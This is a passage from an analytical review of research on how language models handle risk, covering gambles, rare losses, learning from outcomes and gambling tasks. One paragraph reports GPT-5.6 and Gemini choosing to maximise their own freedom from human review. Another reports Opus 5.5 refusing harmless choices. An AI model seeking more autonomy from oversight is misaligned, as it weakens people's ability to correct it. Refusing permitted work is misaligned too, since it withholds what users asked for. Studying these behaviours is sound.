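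To see how steady the newest models are, the researchers rewrote the basic prompt in 37 ways, including as a legal notice and as a drill sergeant's orders. They also made 31 versions to test the effect of an extra sentence, such as a remark that it was Tuesday. The table shows how far each change moved the certainty equivalent, in tokens.

| Model | Spread between repeated answers | Rewritten prompt | Extra sentence | Order of options | Sure amounts shown together or separately |
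|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models by a wide margin, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it in their text as the most stable. The figures are spreads, so a larger number means a less stable model.

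One of the extra sentences was "Most people choose the certain amount in questions like this." Yechiam and Tarabeih had changed GPT-4o's choices with similar reports, so it would count against the copying view if this sentence didn't affect newer models' choices. The table doesn't show whether it affected them, because the figures for rewritten prompts and extra sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions, which could include the one with this sentence.

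Two comparisons among the older OpenAI models support the idea that calculation matters. These models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all eleven sure amounts together instead of separately, and when they explained their thinking first instead of giving only an answer. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, both conditions make it easier to work out the gamble's value and compare it with the sure amount.

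The first comparison has another explanation. The sure amounts ran from 5 to 15, so a model that saw the whole list could switch in the middle and look risk-neutral without calculating anything. The researchers say they present choices one at a time so that models can't use the range as a guide. The comparison between answers given with and without reasoning is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

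The way most of the newest models switch from the gamble to the sure option is also consistent with this view. People usually switch gradually as the sure amount rises. Most of the newest models go from nearly always gambling to nearly always taking the sure amount within a single step, as a model should if it compares the gamble's expected value with the sure amount. However, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched gradually.

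### Older models could calculate too

Mikaelson and colleagues also examined the models' written explanations. They paired an older and a newer model from each of seven families and collected 13,538 cases in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios. Two other language models classified the reasons without being told which model had written each reply.

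Most of the older models also computed expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose against it, and they seldom miscalculated it. Older models more often chose against the expected value because of details in the scenario, while newer models were more likely to ignore the scenario altogether. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

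So models usually changed in how they used the expected value, not in whether they could compute it. OpenAI's models, which show the clearest trend towards risk neutrality, are a partial exception. GPT-4o stated an expected value in 54% of its replies and GPT-5.6 in 94%, so the newer model also calculates more often. This evidence all comes from what the models wrote, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice.

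*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested the role of calculation differently, by giving models no room to calculate. Twelve models had to choose between two investment portfolios by producing a single letter, A or B. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. All twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were risk-averse, but to quite different degrees. Buchanan and Foster estimate that GPT-4o would switch from a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 30% standard deviation only if the second portfolio's return was at least about 11%. They estimate that Qwen3-14B would switch for about 7.5%.

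This result doesn't clearly support the idea that models are risk-neutral only when they can write out the calculation, because the prompt already stated the expected returns. A risk-neutral model could have just picked the larger number. The models could evidently use the numbers, because they reliably favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk when there was one. Buchanan and Foster therefore seem to have measured a preference for safer investments rather than a failure of arithmetic. Investment may also be a special case, since it is the only subject on which even GPT-5.6 chooses cautiously.

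### Large sums

The basic gamble has tiny stakes. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues used dollar gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, with equal probability. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models did not have to work it out.

| Model | Discount on a gamble worth $10 | Discount on a gamble worth $10 million |
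|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

The discount is how far the certainty equivalent falls below the expected value. Sonnet 5 would have accepted about $7.6 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, which has an expected value of $10 million. The models had the expected value available and still chose something else, so the claim that newer models maximise expected value is too strong, even for GPT-5.6.

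Growing more cautious as the stakes rise can be reasonable for a typical person's money. Someone with no other money, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same, would accept the square root of 5 × 15, or about $8.7 million, a discount of 13%. The same person with ordinary savings would hardly care about the risk in a $10 bet. But this caution would be a costly mistake for a large fund that makes many such bets, and Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a manager who tried a model on small sums would not expect it. They don't know the cause, but suggest that the models may have copied human caution about high stakes or learned it in later training.

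Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level. But they behaved very differently in a separate set of plain dollar gambles. The table gives the guaranteed amount that each model treated as equal to an even chance of $400 or nothing. These amounts are converted from the study's scale.

| Model | Certainty equivalent of a gamble worth $200 |
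|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 |
| GLM-5.2 | $65 |

As with the tokens, a result half a step below the expected value counts as neutral, so $190 is neutral here. Qwen3-8B is missing because it always took the sure sum, however small. Llama and Qwen may have looked risk-neutral in the first experiment only because the prompt gave them the expected value.

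GLM-5.2 is a bigger problem for the view, because it is a 2026 model that gave up two thirds of the gamble's value. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 were also more cautious on plain gambles than their predecessors. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, as well as Anthropic's Sonnet, have clearly moved towards expected value, but not all newer models have.

### Other people's risks, and realistic scenarios

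Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. Nine models played the basic gamble for themselves, for another AI system and for a person whose preferences they had to estimate. Five were more cautious for a person than for themselves. The certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 for Kimi K3, from 9.50 to 8.34 for GLM-5.2 and from 9.10 to 7.98 for Opus 5, with smaller drops for Llama 4 and Gemini. When each of the person's tokens was worth $10, Gemini became even more cautious, and Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek also moved slightly towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6's answer did not change with the recipient or the value of the tokens.

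Most people are risk-averse, so a model that accepts 8 sure tokens on someone's behalf may have estimated that person's wishes correctly. GPT-5.6 follows expected value more closely, but in this experiment it would have served a cautious person worse. The result is also somewhat compatible with the copying view, since several new models still choose cautiously on a person's behalf.

The study's thirteen realistic scenarios replaced tokens with things like crop yields, years of life and computing power. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most of them. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk-averse in one, about a teachers' pension fund.

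The fund could earn a fixed annual return for ten years or take an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. A dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%, for an average of $2.16. Because of compounding, a fixed return would have to be about 8% to match that, rather than the 7% average of the two rates. Opus 5 nevertheless took a fixed 6% in one of the printed replies. It had worked out the $2.16, but argued that a fund with fixed obligations loses more from a shortfall than it gains from a surplus. This is a sound reason to be risk-averse and doesn't involve neglecting the payoffs.

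In another scenario, the payoff was the model's own freedom from oversight. Opus 5 chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of making 80 or 10. It replied that autonomy was not something it should try to maximise. GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated that the gamble averaged 45, compared it with a sure 34, and gambled. Their arithmetic was correct, but they treated more autonomy as better because the number was higher. Expected value is a good guide only if the payoffs measure what someone wants.

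Steady answers alone are weak evidence that a model is computing expected value, because following a fixed rule also produces them. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a low result would trigger a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models' answers were far from expected value, yet rewording the prompt moved them by only 1% to 6% of the scale, compared with 15% to 24% in similar scenarios with no stated consequence. The models had apparently adopted a fixed rule never to risk crossing the threshold for the consequence.

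Claude Opus 5.5 departs furthest from the trend because it often refused to choose. It refused every time when it was playing for its own tokens, even though they were worthless, and 69% of the time when it was playing for a person. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the wording than on the decision. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had refused none of about 36,000 requests, so newer models are not always more willing to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis.

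### When prospect theory fits a model that follows expected value

Marks and Vollberg (2026) provide an independent check from October in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, with wins and losses of up to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs. The table shows how often each model took the gamble when the gamble's expected value was above, below or equal to that of the sure option.

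| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| gpt-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| gemini-3-flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| grok-4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| llama-4-maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |
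| gpt-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

The older gpt-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure option, while gpt-5-nano took almost none. Both are small OpenAI models, so size alone can't explain the gap, but gpt-5-nano is a reasoning model and gpt-4o-mini is a conversational one. A gamble in the middle column could still have a positive expected value. An even chance of £4, for example, is worth £2 on average, which is less than a sure £3.

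Despite these results, prospect theory described the choices of eight of the nine models better than a risk-neutral formula did, mainly because of ties. When both options had the same expected value, most models took the sure one, whereas a risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent. Prospect theory can represent this preference, as well as the models' occasional departures from expected value.

Ties account for nearly all of the risk-neutral formula's errors in predicting gpt-5-nano's choices. The model faced 571 ties in about 2,700 choices and took the sure option in 86% of them, or about 491. Marks and Vollberg scored the formula as predicting the gamble in a tie, so these choices count as errors. They make up 18% of all choices, and the formula's overall error rate was also 18%. Taking the sure option in a tie doesn't lower the expected payoff, so prospect theory can best fit the choices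 of a model that follows expected value almost perfectly.

The fitted version of prospect theory also left out probability weighting, which gambles at even odds could hardly have measured. It included loss aversion, but the estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. The good fit is therefore little evidence that these models make human errors.

To study feelings, Marks and Vollberg asked the models how happy or unhappy each win or loss would make them, on a scale from −50 to 50. They did not claim that models feel anything. When gpt-5-nano rated amounts one at a time, the curve fitted to its ratings put a £10 win only about 1.4 times as high as a £1 win. When it rated all the amounts in one list, the ratio was about 9.5, close to the ratio of ten between the amounts themselves. Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people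 in the same task rate the two about equally. This is some evidence against the simple copying view, although Marks and Vollberg suggest that models could have learned the pattern from human writing, which uses positive words more often than negative ones. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did.

Showing the choices in one list also brought gpt-5-nano closer to risk neutrality. It took the gamble in 44% of ties, up from 14%, and the risk-neutral formula fitted its choices best. Because the list contained different gambles, the model could not have done this by switching in the middle of a range, as it could with the eleven token amounts. But kimi-k2.5 took 82% of the favourable gambles when they were listed together, down from 94%, so easier comparison does not always bring a model closer to expected value.

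### What even odds can't show

Every gamble in both studies has even odds, which is enough to rule out the crudest form of probability–payoff confusion in some models. A model that judged only by the chance of winning would always prefer a sure 5 tokens to a 50% chance of 20. GPT-5.6 turned down a sure 9, so the size of the prize must have affected its choice.

Skewed payoffs are a harder test, because a small error about a rare event can reverse the decision. If a model treats a 50% chance as 52%, the basic gamble seems to be worth 10.4 tokens instead of 10. The token experiment cannot detect that difference, because it is smaller than one step between the sure amounts. An error of the same size matters more in the earlier bet that usually wins $1. If the model treats the 5% chance of losing $30 as 3%, the bet seems to be worth 0.97 × $1 − 0.03 × $30 = $0.07 a round, and the model would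 accept it even though it loses an average of 55 cents a round.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that people do not weight probabilities uniformly and that models may not either, and they call for tests of extreme payoffs at very low probability, which matter most for safety. Until someone runs those tests on the same models, risk neutrality at even odds does not show that a model can handle skewed payoffs.

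There is some reason to expect good results, because the expected value of the $30 bet is hardly more difficult to calculate than that of the tokens, and a model that writes out the calculation and follows the answer will refuse the bet. But the newest models departed from expected value mainly when the stakes were large or a bad outcome had serious consequences, and rare disasters usually involve both. The prompts also stated the odds, while an agent often has to estimate them from past outcomes before it can calculate expected value.

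## The view that models err by a different process: odds learned from outcomes

According to the third view, models make errors at rates similar to people's, but through a different process. An agent that has to learn the odds can neglect a rare loss because it hasn't seen the loss yet, or because it reacts once and then carries on as before. It need not have copied the habit from anyone. People neglect rare losses for other reasons, so a model and a person can take the same bad bet equally often. If this view is right, similar error rates on one task don't reliably predict similar rates on another, because the two processes may give different results when the task changes.

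### A hundred rounds with a losing bet

The main evidence comes from *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025). Horowitz and Plonsky had models and people choose between two options 100 times. Nobody told the players the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid, so they never had to pick an option just to learn about it. The 110 people each played one of four tasks. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, cheap models from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

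In Task 1, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gained 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. Task 2 reversed B's gains and losses, so B lost 1 point with probability 0.9 and gained 10 with probability 0.1, for an expected value of +0.1. The models played in two formats. In one, past rounds appeared only in the earlier messages of the conversation. In the other, every new prompt listed all past choices and payoffs.

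| Player | Took B in Task 1 (worth −0.1) | Took B in Task 2 (worth +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation only | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation only | 82% | 49% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

The people and the models all mostly took the losing bet in Task 1, and none of them took the better bet more than half the time in Task 2. On these totals alone, the models seem to make the same errors as people, only slightly more often, which would fit the copying view.

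Expected value is a harsh standard here because the players could not know it. After 100 rounds of Task 1, option B has a positive average if the loss has come up nine times or fewer, a 45% chance. Even a player who averaged every outcome perfectly would therefore favour the losing bet almost half the time. The 0.1-point disadvantage would reach twice the standard error of the average only after more than 4,000 rounds. But the models and the people took the bet well over half the time, so chance in the sample can't fully explain their choices. The mistake was also small, since taking the bet in all 100 rounds would lower a player's expected total by only about 10 points.

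### What players did after the loss

The trial-by-trial data show that the models chose differently from people. When option B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it in the next round. One round later, they chose almost as if the loss had never happened. A very simple rule, choosing whichever option gave more points last time, produces this pattern. In Task 1, the rule matched between 81% and 98% of the models' choices, depending on model and format, but only 67% of people's.

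Option B beats option A in 90% of rounds, so a player who follows this rule will take B about 90% of the time. That rate depends only on how often B wins, so if the loss were 1,000 points instead of 10, the player would still take B about 90% of the time, even though its expected value would be −99.1. The player makes the same choices as someone who confuses probability with expected payoff, but without having to form any view of the probabilities.

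Horowitz and Plonsky did not vary the size of the rare loss, but their Task 4 comes close to testing whether payoff sizes mattered. In each round, exactly one of two options paid out. Each was equally likely to pay, but option A paid 6 and option B paid 9. In the conversation-only format, both models chose the option that had paid in the previous round essentially every time, so they took B only about half the time, while people took it 65% of the time.

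People reacted more strangely to surprising outcomes. In Task 1, 67% of those who had just lost 10 points on option B chose it again in the next round. Surprises also made people change their choice even when the outcome had favored it. Those who had played safe in Task 1 and seen B lose 10 switched to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing it win. In Task 2, people who had just won 10 points on option B chose it again only 33% of the time, compared with 52% after losing 1.

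The rare event's effect on people also came in a delayed wave. It was weakest three rounds after the event and then grew, as if they felt another one was becoming due. Earlier research put the peak at about 12 to 15 rounds after the event. Ori Plonsky and his co-authors had explained the wave by proposing that people search for patterns in the sequence, which would help if the outcomes followed a pattern but is no use when they are random. None of the models showed the wave or the reaction to surprise.

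In the conversation-only format, GPT-4o mini took the better bet in Task 2, option B, 49% of the time. That is well above the human rate, but the sequence of choices doesn't look like good judgment. Of the model's choices, 92% matched the rule of staying after a win and switching after anything else. Option A always pays nothing and option B usually loses 1 point, so a player following this rule switches back and forth for most of the game. That player would choose B about 53% of the time without considering the size of the prize.

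The prompts seriously handicapped the models by making them answer with a single character, so they could not write out an average even when they had the whole record. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models favour the latest outcome because predicting the next word depends most on recent text. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit everything they found. In Task 3, option B paid 8 whenever A paid 6, and both paid nothing otherwise. Gemini with the full list chose B 96% of the time, which fits the long-run average much better than the last outcome. GPT-4o mini in the conversation-only format chose it only 59% of the time, although B never paid less than A.

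### Newer models reading a record

No one seems to have published a rerun of these four tasks on 2026 models. The best evidence on somewhat newer models comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), in which models read a finished record instead of playing. The study tested 20 models, six of them intermediate versions saved during training, and 360 people in the United States, using three pairs of gambles.

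| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative |
|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 (worth 33) | 34% chance of 96 (worth 32.64) |
| 80% chance of 5,000 (worth 4,000) | 3,500 for sure |
| 20% chance of 4 (worth 0.80) | 10% chance of 7 (worth 0.70) |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. A chooser saw either the stated odds or, for each option, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random using those odds. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, which gave 324 questions per model, each asked ten times. The description–history gap is the difference between a model's choices from stated odds and its choices from these lists.

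Across all the questions, the models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like a risk-neutral chooser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5 with the risk-neutral chooser. No model chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with human choices. People's correlation with the risk-neutral chooser was only 0.14, probably because the gambles resemble the classic ones that psychologists designed to expose human departures from expected value.

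The conversational models were also easily swayed by the order of the options and by whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Both affected people much less, which counts against the view that conversational models copied this weakness from them. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found the same sensitivity in November with different problems. When their six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, describing losses instead of gains reduced the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points.

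Replacing the stated odds with lists made little difference to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat more to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models' choices moved far from expected value. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each chooser's decisions. It includes a measure of decisiveness, which is how reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher value under the theory. A score near zero means choosing almost at random, and the fit capped scores at 1,000. The table gives the scores for gains.

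| Chooser | Decisiveness with stated odds | Decisiveness with lists of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 96 | 7 |

The human figures are for the whole group, so they reflect disagreement between people as well as hesitation. Unusually, GPT-4.1 chose almost at random between gains when given lists, and between losses when given stated odds.

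People's choices from lists were less decisive for gains but more decisive for losses, and overall they were closer to expected value than their choices from stated odds. Wulff and colleagues' pooled experiments with people also support this. Switching from stated odds to lists therefore moved people towards expected value but moved models away from it. I would expect a model that had simply copied people to move in the same direction, so this is some of the best evidence that the processes differ.

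 Conversational models' choices nevertheless became more like people's overall, so the lists hid part of the difference while they revealed another.

Chance in the lists can't explain why the conversational models did worse, because the reasoning models read lists drawn in the same way and stayed close to expected value. Chance does matter for the first pair, where the two options are so close in value that random lists of 100 payoffs will put them in the wrong order nearly half the time. The conversational models probably did worse because they lacked room to calculate. A model can work out 80% of 5,000 in very few steps, but averaging 100 payoffs takes many, and a conversational model that has to reply with one letter has nowhere to write them. The conversational models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list was not itself the obstacle.

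Most models came closer to expected value when asked to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so many models may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate responses that gave the choice first from those that gave the explanation first.

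### Where in training the difference arises

Ge and colleagues studied three families of open models, whose developers publish the trained model, and compared a conversational version with one trained for mathematics or reasoning. When the odds were stated, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was closer to expected value in all three families. When the models saw lists of outcomes instead, nearly all the open models moved well away from expected value, including those trained to reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's decisiveness for gains fell from 1,000 to 7. Open models with about 30 billion parameters stayed closer to expected value than those with 7 billion.

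The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family also includes versions saved after each stage of later training. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and the third rewards answers that a program can check. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the last two stages and suspect that the difference arises in the first. The conversational 7B model started from the reasoning model as it was after that first stage. Further training on conversational examples seems to have made its choices less regular, perhaps by teaching it to answer without working through the problem.

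Their own figures suggest that the later stages may have some effect when a model has to read lists. For the 7B reasoning model, the correlation between the fitted formula and the model's choices from lists was 0.61 after the first stage, 0.96 after the second and 1.00 after the third. The correlation measures how regular the choices were, not how good they were. The 32B model showed no such trend.

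Three pairs of gambles are too few to show how models weight probabilities. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the study estimates the weighting parameter γ at 0.81, where 1 means no distortion. Its published 95% interval for γ runs from 1.14 to 1.22, which is entirely above 1 and excludes the estimate. Very different curves evidently fit the same choices about equally well. The interval for people rules out almost nothing, since it runs from 0.01 to 2.21.

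The pairs also contain no outcome rarer than 10%, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how models would handle a disaster with a 1% chance. The models only read the lists, whereas an agent usually must decide which option to try next and when to stop looking.

### Newer models making their own choices

Newer models behave differently from GPT-4o mini when they have to choose repeatedly. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 in a game where the better of two options changes from time to time. The models almost always stayed with the same option after a win, and they switched after a loss much less often than a player who reacts to the last outcome would.

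*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar rigidity in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. In one of its games, two options gave rewards equally often, about a quarter of the time. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the first option in 61% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs, compared with 18 points for people. Since a share can't go below 0% or above 100%, Gemini's spread means most runs stuck to one option nearly throughout.

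Sticking to one option did no harm in that game, but it can in others. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to hand each of 50 tasks to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, the models settled on one agent within the first few rounds and rarely reconsidered, and in many runs they chose the worse one.

These games differ from Horowitz and Plonsky's in at least the feedback players get, which could explain the change. A player who sees both payoffs after each round can always tell which option would have done better, while a player in a typical game of this kind learns only about the option it picked. The newer games also had wins and losses but no rare large payoff, so they can't be used to tell whether the models would neglect one. Still, a stubborn player would probably do badly in Task 1. With probability 0.9, it would win the first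 time it tried option B, then settle on B and stay with it through the losses.

### Rare penalties in the Iowa gambling task

The Iowa gambling task does include rare, large losses. Players draw cards from four decks, and each card brings a reward and sometimes a penalty. The table shows the classic version, with rewards from *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and penalty rates from *BioLLMAgent* (2026).

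| Deck | Reward per card | Cards with a penalty | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 50% | Loss |
| B | $100 | 10% | Loss |
| C | $50 | 50% | Gain |
| D | $50 | 10% | Gain |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave an 80-round version to 120 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They kept the task's structure but changed the story and the payoffs so that the models could not repeat text about it from their training data. All five models beat the people, and all but GPT-4o came close to standard algorithms for this kind of problem.

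Decks C and D are worth the same on average. In the classic version, D's penalties come a fifth as often as C's but are five times as large. A risk-neutral player has no reason to prefer either deck, and a risk-averse one should prefer C for its smaller penalties. A player who judges a deck by how often it brings a penalty will prefer D. The choice between them therefore directly tests whether the frequency of penalties affects choices when average value is held constant.

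In the last ten rounds, people chose the two decks about equally. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini chose D more often, which would be expected if the frequency of penalties affected their choices more than the size. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, chose C more often. Li and colleagues take both patterns as signs that models are more sensitive than people to the frequency of penalties. That reading fits the three models that favored D, but the preference for C looks more like ordinary risk aversion.

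The preference for D also falls short of full confusion between probability and payoff. A player who looked only at how often penalties came would like deck B as much as D, and B's larger rewards would make it even more tempting. By the end, all five models mostly avoided B. Penalty frequency seems to have affected only their choice between the two good decks, so it did not lower their average winnings.

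Past outcomes also seem to have influenced these models for longer than they influenced GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Li and colleagues fitted a formula in which a deck's estimated value is multiplied by a constant factor each round, then rises or falls with the latest outcome if the player chose that deck. An outcome from ten rounds ago keeps about 0.1% of its original weight if the factor is 0.5, and 35% if it is 0.9. All five models had a higher factor than people, so the influence of past outcomes faded more slowly, whereas in Horowitz and Plonsky's models it had seemed to disappear almost at once.

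Differences in set-up probably explain much of this contrast. Li and colleagues listed all the model's past results in each prompt and asked for its reasons before its choice. They also told players that some decks were worse than others and that they could win by avoiding the bad ones. Horowitz and Plonsky gave no such hint and limited the answer to one character. Most of the models in the Iowa study were also larger or better at reasoning. The conclusion that models forget everything but the last outcome is therefore too broad, even for models of that period.

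Ho and colleagues later tested small open models on the Iowa task and found that they learned at about the same pace as people. They also prompted the models to imagine an emotional scene before playing. On average this made no significant difference, but in some set-ups an anger-inducing scene made a model less sensitive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks. An agent's handling of rare losses may therefore depend partly on unrelated text earlier in its context.

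### Stated odds in the Cambridge gambling task

In Li and colleagues' second test, the Cambridge gambling task, players knew the odds. Each round showed ten boxes of two types, in a ratio from 6:4 to 9:1, with a coin hidden in one of them. Players guessed which type of box hid the coin and staked between 5% and 95% of their points. They won or lost the amount staked, and their score reset to 100 every eight rounds.

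The models almost always guessed the more common type, while people often did not when the ratio was 6:4. But a correct guess earned the same reward for either type, so the guess more likely to be correct also had the higher expected payoff. The models' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they can tell probability from expected payoff.

People staked around a quarter of their points at 6:4 and much more as the odds improved. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% at every ratio, close to the 95% that maximises the expected score. GPT-4o generally staked less than half at every ratio, which is harder to defend because a risk-neutral player should stake the maximum throughout and a cautious one should stake far less at 60% than at 90%. Gemini staked even less, usually under 30%, though it raised its stakes when the odds were best.

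Li and colleagues also report that all five models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely. This would be the opposite of how people distort stated odds. However, their formula uses the distorted probability as the chance that the player will guess each type. A player who rightly guesses the common type every time will therefore seem to distort probabilities strongly. The estimate may mostly reflect how consistently the models guessed the common type.

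### Missing the event and giving it too little weight

In all these experiments, a player can neglect a rare event either because it never appeared in the sample or because the player saw it and gave it too little weight. These causes need different remedies, but counting bad choices doesn't show which one is responsible.

Suppose an agent keeps playing the earlier bet, which wins $1 in 95% of rounds and loses $30 in the rest. If it settles on a choice after five rounds, there is a 77% chance that it has not yet seen a loss. Only a longer record or a statement of the odds can correct that, and the newer models are likely to neglect the rare loss because they tend to settle early.

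The mistake is harder to correct in the mirror image of this bet, where the agent usually loses $1 but occasionally wins $30. If it loses $1 a few times and gives up, it will never see the $30 prize, unless something shows it the payoffs of options it didn't choose. An agent that keeps taking the original, losing bet will eventually see the $30 loss and can change its mind.

Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment is mainly evidence of the other cause. Over 100 rounds of Task 1, a player would see the loss about ten times, and in one format the prompt included every instance. The models still took the losing bet in most rounds. A longer record would not have helped them much, but working out the average might have. An agent that keeps written lessons instead of outcomes could lose track of the loss in another way, by leaving it out of those lessons.

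Reasoning seems to help models more with weighing evidence than with finding it. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the two skills separately. Extended reasoning greatly improved how models combined the evidence they had, but only modestly improved their choice of what to sample. This is consistent with how well frontier reasoning models did on Ge and colleagues' lists, where the samples were already provided. If the pattern holds for skewed payoffs, better reasoning will remove much of the underweighting, but agents will still be calculating correctly from samples that are too small.

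Economists have a way to separate the causes in people that would also work for models. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, Aydogan and Gao (2020) had each person draw every outcome from a finite set without replacement, so that what people saw matched the true odds exactly. A model could play through 100 outcomes that include exactly five losses of $30, and then play again with the option to stop at any point. If it refused the bet in the first game and took it in the second, the error would come from its sampling. Raising the loss to $300 in the first game would show whether the model responds to the size of a loss it has certainly seen.

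## Whether models prefer the likelier win when the odds are stated

An agent may ignore a rare loss because it has never seen one, but stating the odds rules out that explanation. If a model still prefers a likely small win to an unlikely large one with a higher expected payoff, it is either cautious or confusing probability with expected payoff. Pairs of bets like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic help distinguish the two, because a model that chooses the likelier win out of caution should also put a higher price on it.

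### Choosing and pricing the same bets

By May 2026, a researcher had posted the results of such an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researcher had preregistered it, putting the plan on record in advance. The models faced 28 pairs of bets, each with a P-bet (a likely small win) and a D-bet (an unlikely large one). In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one was modestly better. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as a check.

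For each pair, the researcher asked three questions in separate sessions: which bet the model preferred, what it would sell the P-bet for, and what it would sell the D-bet for. The researcher asked each question ten times in each of three formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. That makes 25,920 calls (36 pairs × 3 questions × 10 repeats × 3 formats × 2 settings × 4 models).

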